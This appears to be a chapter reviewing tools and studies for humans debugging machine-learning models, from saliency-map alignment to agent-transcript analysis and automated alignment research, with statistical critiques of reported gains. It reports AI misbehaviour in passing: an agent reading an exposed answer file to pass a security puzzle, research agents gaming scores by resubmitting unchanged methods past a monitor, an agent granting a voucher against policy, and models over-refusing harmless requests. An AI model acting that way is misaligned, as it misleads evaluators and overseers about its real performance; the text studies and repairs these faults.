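Marking the gel told the network what to ignore. Some tools go further and ask people to draw where the model should look. *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (2022) presents GRADIA, a training method that combines the usual loss with a measure of how far the model's saliency map is from the person's drawing:

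loss for an example = α × (prediction loss) + (1 − α) × (difference between the maps)

The maps come from Grad-CAM, which weights each of a late layer's activation maps by its effect on a class's score and then adds them up. The practitioner can choose a low α for images that the model classified correctly but for a bad reason, so that training concentrates on the map.

The researchers trained a network to label people in photographs as men or women. One annotator reviewed 750 validation images and redrew the map for 295 that had a wrong prediction, a bad map or both. The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it further from its existing weights. Three people judged whether the map for each of 750 test images showed enough of the person and no irrelevant objects.

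| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with redrawn maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction, reasonable map | 306 | 518 |
| Correct prediction, unreasonable map | 310 | 104 |
| Wrong prediction, reasonable map | 33 | 94 |
| Wrong prediction, unreasonable map | 101 | 34 |

The share of reasonable maps rose from 45.2% to 81.6%, but accuracy rose only from 82.13% to 82.93%, which is six more photographs classified correctly. Most of the bad maps evidently had little to do with the errors. The network may also have learned to produce better maps without much change in what it relied on. Photographs with the surrounding objects moved or removed would have been a better test, since the original test set probably contained the same misleading objects as the training set.

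The drawings helped more when training data were scarce. GRADIA improved the AUC by 7.7% over ordinary training with one training image per class, and by 1.9% with 50 per class. A drawing takes much longer than a label, but it may be worth the effort when there are few labels to learn from.

#### Two days with DeepFuse

*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes DeepFuse, a tool for reducing this effort. An object detector lists what the saliency maps cover, and the user decides which kinds of object are relevant. The software then flags suspicious maps and suggests better outlines, which the user can accept or redraw.

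Twelve people who build machine-learning models, half from universities and half from industry, tried it on another classifier of men and women. The researchers had added a green star to a third of the images of men in the training set as a spurious cue. In the validation and test sets, they put stars on all the images of women and none of the images of men. The network's test accuracy was 47.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

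On the first day, each participant spent about 25 minutes checking maps and correcting outlines. Fine-tuning took several hours, so they came back the next day to compare the results.

| Network | Test accuracy | Reasonable maps |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| Fine-tuned without the participants' outlines | 79.0% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned with the outlines, average of 12 | 82.95% | 89.55% |

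Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. The outlines added about four percentage points of accuracy, or 20 of the 500 test images, and all 12 participants' networks beat the one fine-tuned without outlines. The researchers report that this difference is highly significant, but their test treated the single comparison network as 12 separate results. Fine-tuning that network several times would have shown how much its accuracy varies by chance.

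The test set also makes it hard to tell what the networks learned. If the fine-tuning included validation images, a network could have learned to associate stars with women, which would raise its score on a test set with the same arrangement. Testing on photographs without stars would have ruled this out.

Participants were positive about the tool, but two thought their usual methods were more effective. Six pointed out that people may disagree about which parts of an image a model should use. The researchers note that this problem matters more for tasks such as reading chest X-rays, where drawing an outline requires expert knowledge.

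### Removing features and rules

Redrawing maps one image at a time is slow if the same unwanted feature affects thousands of predictions. A person can instead judge the feature itself and remove it from the model.

FIND, a tool that Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni presented in 2020, does this for convolutional networks that classify text. Each of the network's final features responds to certain short phrases. FIND collects the phrases that activate a feature most strongly and draws them as a word cloud. If people consider the words irrelevant to the task, the software disables the feature:

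class probabilities = softmax((W × Q) f + b)

Here f is the list of feature values, W holds their weights for each class, and b is the bias. Q is a table of ones and zeros that multiplies W entry by entry. A feature that responds to women's names, with a value of 2 and a weight of 1.5 for "abusive", adds 3 to that class's score. Setting its entry in Q to zero removes this contribution. The software then retrains the last layer so that the remaining features can compensate.

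The researchers recruited crowd workers to judge the word clouds. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a review by two of the researchers, reports that FIND worked better on obvious faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on subtle ones. A subtle fault can arise when a model trained on reviews of one kind of product has to judge reviews of another. The words in its features may look reasonable even if they don't suit the new product.

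#### Editing learned rules

*A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) describes RulesLearner, a tool that lets people edit the rules that make up the model. It uses deep learning to find rules such as "the verb is in the past tense and belongs to a list of buying verbs". Users can remove rules, or drop and add conditions, and immediately see which example sentences are affected.

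Six engineers built models to find sentences about communication in business contracts. The training sentences came from one company's contracts, and the test sentences came from other companies' contracts. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of retrieved sentences that are relevant with the share of relevant sentences that are retrieved.

| Model | F1 on test sentences |
|---|---|
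| Neural network alone | 0.36 to 0.44, depending on its size |
| One engineer, rules written from scratch | 0.22 |
| One engineer with over ten years' experience, rules written from scratch | 0.56 |
| Best of four engineers who edited learned rules | 0.55 |
| Worst of the four | 0.11 |

The best result suggests that learned rules can help an engineer match a much more experienced colleague. But only four engineers edited learned rules and two wrote rules from scratch, so differences in their skill could explain almost any result in the table. The study also doesn't compare the edited rules with the unedited ones, so it is unclear what the engineers' edits contributed.

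The worst-performing engineer's rules scored 0.78 on the training sentences but only 0.11 on the test. She said she hadn't worked on communication clauses before. She may have overfitted the training data by choosing rules for their training scores, which the tool displayed throughout.

#### Features inside a language model

Larger models have too many internal features for anyone to review them all. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, narrow them down with a method called SHIFT. The method uses sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. The software finds the features that most affect a classifier's answers. A person then reads texts that activate these features and removes the features that shouldn't affect the answers.

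The researchers tested this on short biographies of professors and nurses. In the training set, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels did not distinguish profession from gender. On a balanced test set, the classifier was right about 62% of the time. Removing features related to gender raised this to about 88%, and then retraining the classifier raised it to about 93%, which is about as good as a classifier trained on balanced data.

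This is one of the clearest examples of human knowledge improving a model, because the training set did not show which of the two explanations was right, whereas the researchers judged the features themselves and knew that gender was the cue. Later work suggests that sparse autoencoders may not be necessary for this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoder features could reveal spurious cues in data sets, but that simpler methods achieved similar results.

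### Cues that nobody suspects

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew about the cue before anyone looked for it. The evidence from text models was also narrow by 2021. Of the 15 studies Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni selected for their review, 13 included text classification and only two debugged pretrained language models. Four studies simulated the human feedback, and five used the same collection of newsgroup posts, which is known for irrelevant clues such as the punctuation habits of particular authors.

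In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder situation, in which the person inspecting a network doesn't know what cue it may have learned. They trained networks on images, including medical scans, to which they had added a cue that gave away the class (a visible tag, a stripe or a blurred background), and trained normal networks for comparison. Then they checked whether three kinds of explanation could reveal the difference to such a person: saliency maps, methods that measure a network's reliance on a named concept, and methods that find the training examples most responsible for a prediction.

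The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue, especially for the blur. This is partly because a saliency map shows where a network is sensitive but not what it responds to there. If a map marks the background, the network could be responding to blur, colour or an object. A concept method can test for blur, but only if someone thinks to test for it. Saliency maps also produced false alarms by marking cues even when the network didn't rely on them.

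In studies where people do notice bad explanations, the researchers have often prepared them to do so. Schramowski and colleagues told 106 people the correct rule for classifying tiny black-and-white images, then showed them a model that was learning to classify them. When the explanations marked the wrong pixels, people trusted the model less, even after its predictions had become accurate. All 12 DeepFuse participants recognised the effect of the green star, but the researchers had chosen people who understood this kind of bias and had discussed it with them beforehand.

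Some evidence suggests that people can do without such hints. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 students with some knowledge of machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and afterwards 25 did. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. But snow is easy to see and name, so the result doesn't contradict Adebayo and colleagues' finding about blur.

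Clustering the maps can also reveal a cue that nobody suspected, such as the aeroplane padding, which people had already missed in the individual maps. But it works only if the cue leaves a recognisable pattern in the maps, and a slight blur across the whole image might not.

Sometimes people can correct a model without identifying the cue it relies on. The plant biologist didn't need to know that infection changed the gel, because a rule against using the background excludes every cue there, including unknown ones. This approach works only if the expert can say which part of the input should matter, and the model can still use a misleading cue on the leaf itself, such as a difference in lighting.

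Ross and colleagues suggest a method that doesn't require even this much knowledge. The software trains a model, marks the features that model was most sensitive to as irrelevant, and trains another model that has to find a different way to classify the examples. It repeats this until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. On the digits with grey patches, the second model recovered normal accuracy, although nobody had identified the patches beforehand. A domain expert would still have to choose among the models, since the wrong one would score better on a validation set with the same patches.

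## Debugging language models, and using them to debug

The classifier that SHIFT repaired could only output "professor" or "nurse", so its mistakes were easy to count. A chatbot built on a large language model can answer one question in thousands of acceptable ways, which nobody can list in advance. There is also much more text to check when the model works as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal and using tools such as a web browser. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Introducing Docent* that a test of 100 tasks, run ten times each, produces millions of tokens (the word fragments that these models read and write). Few people would read all of that to find a handful of broken tasks.

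Repairs are different too, because training a large language model from scratch costs far more than most users can pay, and companies don't release the weights of many models. People therefore fine-tune an existing model or change the things around it.

### Which changes alter the model

| Change | Alters the weights? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the fine-tuning data or the reward, then retrain | Yes | In every later use of the model |
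| Rewrite the prompt | No | While the new prompt is in place |
| Correct the documents the software retrieves, or how it splits them | No | While the software uses the corrected text |
| Give an agent missing tools or access | No | While the agent works in that environment |
| Edit a message in the middle of an agent's run | No | For that run |

Suppose a shop's chatbot promises refunds within 60 days when the limit is 30. If the software gave the model an old policy page, someone has to replace the page. If the software split the page into passages and separated "30 days" from the heading "Refunds", the preprocessing is at fault. If the model received the right passage but didn't use it, a new prompt could instruct it to quote the policy before answering. These repairs need no training, so they work immediately, but the fault may return when someone removes them.

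Debugging a language model mostly means rewriting prompts, according to *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), and people often struggle to put what they want into words. A prompt can also overfit the sample questions used to refine it, and because the model's answers usually vary from run to run, a useless rewording may seem to work by chance.

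### A complete loop on fine-tuning data

Developers often fine-tune a model in two stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers, then trains on preference pairs, each containing a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. A common method for the second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The model can also learn incidental features the chosen answers share, such as bold text or flattery. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models can misbehave broadly even when only a fairly small part of their training data is incorrect.

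Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for such patterns in Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 preference pairs. Their loop works like this:

1. The software runs the prompts and answers through a language model and uses a sparse autoencoder to record which internal features are active.
2. It clusters features that tend to occur in the same prompts. Separately, it clusters features that tend to differ between chosen and rejected answers in the same way.
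3. It calculates which differences between answers are unusually strong for each kind of prompt.
4. Another language model describes the clusters, and a person explores them on a map and reads the examples behind them.
5. The person decides what the model shouldn't learn, changes the data or the reward, and repeats the preference training from the same starting point.

The calculation in step 3 is

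Δ = (average difference for this kind of prompt) − (average difference for all other prompts)

Suppose a "praise" feature is on average 0.30 higher in chosen answers than in rejected ones when the prompt is about physics, but only 0.05 higher elsewhere. Then Δ is 0.25, and the physics prompts are worth inspecting. Subtracting the average difference on other prompts matters because chosen answers may be longer in general, which would make many features look more active everywhere.

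Using the map, the researchers found pairs in which a harmful request was framed as fiction, and the chosen answer complied while the rejected one refused. They also found invented web links in answers about sensitive topics, and praise for people who asked nonsensical physics questions. Goodfire, which developed the method and is building it into a product, also reports in *Predictive Data Debugging* a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Someone writing tests in advance would probably not think to check for this.

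#### Changing the reward

One way to stop a model learning a pattern is to delete the examples that teach it. Another is to subtract a penalty from the reward r:

new reward = r − λs

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the pattern, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In theory, the best model under this kind of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward / β)

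where β limits how far the model can move from its starting point. Take two equally likely answers, one with invented links and one without, and let β be 1. If the links earn an extra reward of 1, their probability rises from 50% to 73%. With s = 1 for the answer with links, a λ of 1 cancels the extra reward and leaves the probability at 50%. A λ of 2 lowers it to 27%, so a penalty can teach the opposite of what the data reward.

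#### Before and after retraining

Bhalla and colleagues retrained four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Preference training on the original data improved general test scores but made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the improvement in general scores.

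The rarer faults were harder to repair. The researchers compared ordinary training with their best intervention for each of four faults, which were the invented links, the physics flattery, the fan fiction and a tendency to recognise test questions. All four became less common on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Choosing the best intervention each time may also make the results look slightly better than they are.

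Some of these clusters make up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too little signal. A fault can also come from outside the data being inspected. Deleting the fan fiction from the preference pairs didn't stop the model from writing it, and the researchers found a much larger cluster of fan fiction in the earlier fine-tuning data.

When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model often used fewer tables and emoji too. Penalties based on sparse autoencoder features were more selective but reduced the targeted formatting less.

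*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a simpler repair. Models trained on many examples of rejecting false statements had started to reject true ones. Removing some of those examples or adding examples that accept true statements made this less common after retraining. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false statements.

These experiments are good evidence that editing fine-tuning data can repair a model, but weaker evidence that the map is useful. Bhalla and colleagues checked the map's predictions against what models learned. The match was close for features of answers (R² = 0.9, where 1 is perfect) and looser for patterns tied to particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58). This checks the calculation behind the map, but not whether people find more faults with the map than by searching the data in another way. The method also requires access to the fine-tuning data. Ai2, which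 develops the OLMo models, had made its whole fine-tuning pipeline public, but someone who rents a closed model can't search the data it was trained on.

### Comparing answers side by side

After retraining, the practitioner has to find out whether the new model is better. When the output is free text, developers often ask another language model to judge pairs of answers. Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) at Google built *LLM Comparator*, a tool for examining these judgements.

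The judge rates each pair on a scale from 1.5 (the new model is much better) to −1.5 (the old one is much better). The software averages several ratings and may count an average above 0.3 as a win and one below −0.3 as a loss. Averaging hides disagreement, since three ratings of 1.5 and three of −1.5 average zero, just as six ties do.

LLM Comparator shows the two answers side by side and highlights the words they share. Charts show how often each model wins on different kinds of prompt, such as coding or email. The software also groups the judge's reasons under headings such as "is more concise" and counts how often the judge favoured each model for each kind of reason. Users can search for phrases that are common in only one model's answers, or write a small function that counts words or detects bullet points.

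Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use LLM Comparator on their own recent comparisons. Some began by reading examples, partly because they didn't trust the model that judged the answers. One hid the scores and tried to predict them. Three looked for signs of faults they already knew about, such as the phrase "I'm sorry", which often begins a refusal. Others started from the charts, and one of them looked into a high win rate and found a set of answers that were far too short.

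The tool attracted over 400 users within three months, so people evidently found it useful. But the study didn't follow any of these discoveries through to a retrained model, and it had no comparison group working with spreadsheets, which many of these teams had used before.

### Rewinding an agent's run

Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger for teams of agents that work by messaging each other. It saves the agents' state before every message, so a user can go back to any point, edit the message and let the agents continue from there. It also draws each attempt as a column of coloured blocks, so the user can see where two attempts diverge. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

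The researchers tested it on two questions that a team of five agents consistently got wrong. One asked how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks had in the 1977 season. The agents exchanged 71 messages before giving a wrong answer.

Six people first worked on two questions, one with AGDebugger and one with a version that lacked rewinding and the overview. Five preferred the full version, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both. They spent about ten of their 15 minutes reading before editing anything.

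Eight other people then received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. They made 24 edits:

| Edit | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Make an instruction more specific | 14 | Sort the table by walks and read the first row |
| Simplify it | 5 | Find the player, and leave the at-bats for later |
| Change the plan | 5 | Look for a Python library with baseball statistics |

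Only two of the eight succeeded. Both had edited messages near the start of the run, whereas later edits often had little visible effect, perhaps because the agents were still following earlier messages. Participants rated the rewinding feature 4.9 out of 5 and said it helped them understand what the agents were doing.

Even a successful edit fixes only one run. To prevent the same error next time, a developer would have to change an agent's standing instructions or its code. AGDebugger let people change the instructions, but nobody did, apparently because they were afraid of breaking something they didn't understand.

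### Letting a model read the transcripts

Reading took up most of the time in that study. Docent, a tool Meng and colleagues built at the research organisation Transluce, uses a language model to do this reading. The model summarises the transcripts, searches them for anything the user describes in words, and groups the results. The user can then edit a run and restart it to test an explanation.

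Meng and colleagues tried Docent on InterCode, a set of computer security puzzles. GPT-4o had solved 68.6% of them, averaged over five runs of 79 tasks. When they asked Docent why the agent got stuck, many of the answers involved missing software. They installed the missing packages and turned on internet access, and the score rose to 78%, or about 37 more successful runs out of 395. The original score had underestimated GPT-4o because the test was faulty.

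Eleven tasks still had no successful run. Four were broken, for example because the official answer was out of date. The agent solved five of the other seven after a person gave it hints or edited its work. These successes show how close it had come, but a hint to open a file called "hidden" gives away much of the solution.

Docent also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved a puzzle in another set by reading the answer in a file that someone had left exposed by mistake, so the success should not have counted. With the answer removed, the model failed all ten attempts.

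These examples come from the developers and are not backed by a user study. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contain false positives, so users need to check its claims against the transcripts. Transluce has since made this easier by adding an agent that investigates a whole collection of runs and cites the transcripts it relied on. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise recommends checking a sample of the results after the first automatic scan.

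### Agents that diagnose and repair models

In these examples, a person still chose the repair. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave that job to AI agents as well. The researchers chose ten faults, including deception, flattery and made-up claims, and small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

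An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote the code. Another model checked that the method didn't use test data or copy a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received its scores, and tried again. The agent worked from text and numbers, so it didn't need pictures.

For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

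share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a share of 0.5, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.2. The software combined the shares with a geometric mean, here √(0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.32. If the score on even one test didn't improve, the result was zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on only some of the tests.

The agents reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Their top methods also improved results on a test the agents had not seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the faults, the repaired models did better in almost every case.

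#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was uneven. The agents could see their scores and try again, and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, so they couldn't notice if one test hadn't improved. Because the score was a geometric mean, one such test was enough to reduce it to zero.

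A second experiment shows more about what human guidance adds. In 30 new runs the agents started from one of the human ideas, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. One more human idea made little difference to agents that had all read the same published research, so the result doesn't mean that human ideas are useless.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases in which an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, but the monitor might have missed a more deceptive agent.

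The approach may also work on much larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that version's alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours, using around 2,400 examples. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The score covers only the ten faults Sonnet was trying to reduce, so it doesn't show that the two versions were similarly safe overall.

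### What people still contribute

Like automatic architecture search, the agents relied on a score that people had chosen. Chen and colleagues picked the faults and checked the tests. When agents worked on only one test for a fault, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Somebody has to notice a problem, such as flattery about physics or stories about dead fish, and find a way to measure it before an agent can improve the score.

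Software can do part of the work of spotting failures. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) describes a system that builds its own list of failure types from agents' transcripts. Experts had already made lists by studying about 500 transcripts from each of three tests. The software's list covered at least 70% of the experts' failure types on every test, and 90.9% on one. It also included some that didn't fit the experts' categories, such as an agent announcing a new plan and never carrying it out.

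A transcript isn't always enough to decide whether a behaviour is a fault. Meng and colleagues found a customer service agent that gave a $100 voucher to an airline passenger whose wife had died. This broke the rules, which allowed vouchers only for customers who complained and asked for compensation. The airline might want to correct the agent, or it might prefer to change the rule.

*Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, notes that even people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy. Transluce now lets users label individual runs and refine a vague idea of a fault into detailed rules for a model to apply. This makes judgements easier to repeat, but if a rule is bad, the model will repeat the same error.

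Some research problems have no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents' work on such problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. People would then believe that a repair had worked when it hadn't. Involving a person in the process gives little protection if that person can't recognise the errors.

People also have knowledge that they haven't written down. The LLM Comparator users who searched for "I'm sorry" had personal collections of bad response patterns to check for. In the AGDebugger study, some people asked the web-browsing agent to visit three sites at once, which failed because the agent could follow only one instruction at a time. The agent's developers knew this and could have told users in one sentence of the manual.

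Preferences are harder to document, because people may not know what they want until they see the work in progress. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. One user, working on their own project, returned to the point before the agent began building and reminded it to settle the design first. On the new branch, the agent asked the user about the details before it wrote any code.

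## How much of the measured gain comes from the person and the picture

People can use pictures to steer agents, correct labels and repair networks. To find out how much the pictures help, researchers have to measure the model before and after a change and rule out other reasons for the difference. Many papers don't include even the before-and-after measurement.

### How often researchers make a change and measure it

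Subramonyam and Hullman started with 414 papers on visual tools for machine learning, published between 2010 and 2022. They kept the 76 that explained how a tool could help people change a model and included some kind of evaluation, then studied 52 of these in depth. Although this selection favoured papers about changing models, only 27 of the 52 described a change that someone had actually made. Experts made the changes in 15 of these papers, and the papers' own authors made them in the other 12. Another 15 papers described changes that someone could make, and 10 described none.

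Only 19 of the 52 papers described or measured the effect of a change on the model. All of them included a case study, and about two thirds reported users' opinions, but eight measured how well people performed with the tool. These counts are approximate because the two researchers divided the papers between them, and most had only one reader.

Xing and colleagues found more activity in their 184 papers, which all come from one conference between 2016 and 2025:

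| What the paper reports | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A change made within the visual tool | 111 | 60.3% |
| A change made outside it | 23 | 12.5% |
| Only an envisioned change | 22 | 12.0% |
| No change | 28 | 15.2% |

Of these papers, 73% report an actual change, compared with 52% in the older review. Xing and colleagues estimate that changes within the tool have become more common over the decade, so practice may have improved. But they also count rewording a prompt as a change, and the two reviews selected their papers differently.

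In the workflows for developing models, people adjusted hyperparameters most often. They less often changed the architecture (about 15 papers), the type of model (about 12) or the training objective (about 10). An automatic search can also adjust hyperparameters, so a person may add relatively little to the most common change.

Xing and colleagues write that development workflows account for "80% (n=118)" of the 184 surveyed systems, but 118 is 64% of 184. The share would be 80% if the count also included the 29 papers that cover both developing a model and using it.

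A bigger problem is their conclusion that the survey provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics. They recorded whether a paper reported a change, but not whether the change improved the model or whether someone could have made it without a visualisation. The papers they surveyed also come mostly from people presenting their own tools, who have little reason to publish cases where the tool failed. The survey is good evidence of what people do with visual tools, but it can't show how much the tools help.

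### Other reasons a model might improve

Suppose someone studies a visualisation, changes a model and retrains it, and accuracy rises from 72% to 75%. The visualisation may have suggested the change, but other things could explain some or all of the three-point gain.

Some remedies improve many networks, whether or not anyone has looked inside them. The CNNVis expert repaired a stalled network with batch normalisation, and it performed 1.9 points better than the original. *ImageNet pre-trained models with batch normalization* (2016) reports results for the same remedy on networks that already trained well. Top-1 error fell from 42.6% to 39.9% for AlexNet and from 28.7% to 26.9% for VGG19, a deeper network. Nobody inspected the filters or adjusted the learning rate by hand during training. The CNNVis expert might therefore have gained much of the 1.9 points without visualising the network.

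People can also repair stalled training with much simpler information. When engineers at the Berkeley Vision and Learning Center (BVLC, 2014) replicated AlexNet, they found that the loss stayed flat if certain biases started at 1. The network trained after they changed the starting value to 0.1.

A weak starting point makes a large gain easier. The fictional data scientist in REMAP, for example, gained ten points partly because he started with a tiny network. A fairer baseline is the best model someone could have built without the visualisation, using the same time and computing power.

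Longer training can also improve a model. Yang and colleagues do not report a result for Reweighter's extra fine-tuning without the expert's corrections, so it is unclear how much of the 3.5-point gain came from the training alone. The DeepFuse study made this comparison, and ordinary fine-tuning accounted for 31 of the 35 points gained.

Researchers also choose which cases to publish. Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers usually present one to three successful examples and rarely explain how the authors found them. This selection can make a useless tool look helpful. Suppose a tool has no effect on average, but the results vary from case to case with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the researchers try ten cases and publish the best, they will report a gain of about 1.5 points on average. Tool designers also tend to use familiar data sets such as ImageNet and CIFAR-10,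 where they may only rediscover patterns people already knew.

People who helped design a tool may use it better than others would. Subramonyam and Hullman found several papers in which the same experts advised on the design and later evaluated the tool. In Reweighter's accuracy comparison, for example, all four participants had helped develop the tool. Yang and colleagues also had two newcomers try it, and both found bad labels, but they were not in that comparison. For Blocks, Alsallakh and colleagues analysed the networks themselves and asked one outside expert for feedback.

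Using the same images to find a fault and to measure the repair is also risky. Suppose Tiny VGG's ten classes are all equally hard, with a true accuracy of 70%, and each has 50 validation images. By chance, the lowest class score will be about 60% on average. If a practitioner picks that class for repair and then tests it on new images, its accuracy will probably return to about 70%, even if the repair did nothing. If the practitioner tests it on the old images, the repair may have been fitted to those images. The CNNPruner researchers took this second risk with their test photographs.

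### How much a test score varies by chance

Even with a good baseline, one model can beat another by luck, because the test images are only a sample of those the models might have to classify. If a model gets a share p of n test images right, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Reweighter's automatic method scored 71.9% on 1,497 test images, with a standard error of about 1.2 points and a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points either way. On a different sample of the same size, the same model could easily have scored 70% or 74%.

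After the expert's corrections, the score was 75.4%, with a margin of about 2.2 points. This gives a range of 73.2% to 77.6%, compared with 69.6% to 74.2% for the old model. The ranges overlap, but this is not enough to attribute the improvement to chance, because both models classified the same images and an unusually easy test set would have raised both scores.

A paired comparison looks only at the images on which the models differ. Let b be the number that only the new model gets right, and c the number that only the old model gets right. Then

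gain = (b − c) / n

standard error of the gain = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The gain of 3.5 points means that b is about 52 larger than c. Yang and colleagues don't report the two numbers separately, but invented values show why they matter:

| Only the old model right | Only the new model right | Gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 82 | 3.5 points | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| 200 | 252 | 3.5 points | 0.7 to 6.3 points |

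The gain is more certain in the top row because the models disagree less often. Even if their errors were unrelated, which is unlikely for a network and a fine-tuned copy of it, the margin of error would be about 3.2 points. The gain is 3.5 points, so chance in the test sample probably doesn't explain all of it.

The expert's first adjustments raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, or about 12 images. If the models disagreed on 112 images, as in the top row, the margin of error would be 1.4 points, so the gain could easily be luck.

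Paired comparisons also need fewer images. At accuracies of around 72%, measuring a gain to within one percentage point takes about 15,500 images per model if each model has a separate test set. If both models classify the same images and disagree on 5% of them, about 1,900 images are enough. This precision is useful because, according to one of the experts Yang and colleagues interviewed, a gain of nearly one point can be valuable in practice.

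None of these margins account for the randomness of training. Yang and colleagues averaged the automatic methods' scores over three runs but mention no repeated runs for the expert's corrections. However, the four experts who used Reweighter made different corrections and all reached accuracies between 75.1% and 75.6%, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain the gain. The extra fine-tuning that all four networks received may also have contributed.

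### Checking the AlexNet baseline

Alsallakh and colleagues reported a much larger gain from adding branches to AlexNet, with top-1 error falling by 8.3 points and top-5 error by 6.6. They used ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so the 95% margin of error for each top-1 score is less than half a point. The baseline is a greater source of doubt, because its error rates were higher than those AlexNet's designers had published.

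The difference may come from cropping. AlexNet takes a square image slightly smaller than the prepared photograph. The quickest test uses only the central square. AlexNet's designers averaged the predictions from ten crops (the centre, the four corners, and the mirror images of all five), which usually reduces the error a little.

| Network | Crops per photograph | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
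| AlexNet as published | Ten | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| BVLC's replication of AlexNet | One | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| CaffeNet, a slightly altered replication | One | 42.6% | 19.6% |
| Standard AlexNet in the Blocks study | Not stated | 42.6% | 19.6% |
| AlexNet with batch normalisation | One | 39.9% | 18.1% |
| AlexNet with branches | Not stated | 34.33% | 13.02% |

CaffeNet, also from BVLC, has the same error rates as the baseline in the Blocks study. BVLC tested CaffeNet on the central crop alone. Alsallakh and colleagues trained their own network with Caffe, BVLC's software, so they may well have taken their baseline from CaffeNet's published figures. Either way, 42.6% is a normal error rate for AlexNet with one crop, and the lower published figure is not directly comparable.

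It is still unclear whether the network with branches was tested on one crop per image or ten. If it was one, the full gains of 8.3 and 6.6 points stand. If it was ten, the cropping might account for about two points of the top-1 gain, judging by other AlexNet results, leaving more than six. Choosing the best moment to stop training probably made little difference, because the best validation accuracy during training of BVLC's AlexNet was only about 0.2 points above the released version's.

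The branches also did much better than batch normalisation, which reduced the errors by 2.7 and 1.5 points. But the benefits of the two may overlap, since both can make early layers easier to train. Alsallakh and colleagues report no result for a network with both, so someone who already used batch normalisation might have gained less from the branches.

The improvement is therefore probably real, and most of it remains even under the least favourable assumption about cropping. But a better baseline can't show whether Alsallakh and colleagues needed the view to think of adding the branches. Testing that would take an experiment with people who work without the view.

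### What a fair experiment would involve

Suppose 32 practitioners each repair two faulty image classifiers, one with the view and the other with their usual tools, including code, summary statistics and the ability to open individual images. Half of them start with the view, and the researchers vary which classifier comes with it, so that neither practice nor one classifier being easier to repair favours either condition. Each repair is limited to three hours and ten training runs.

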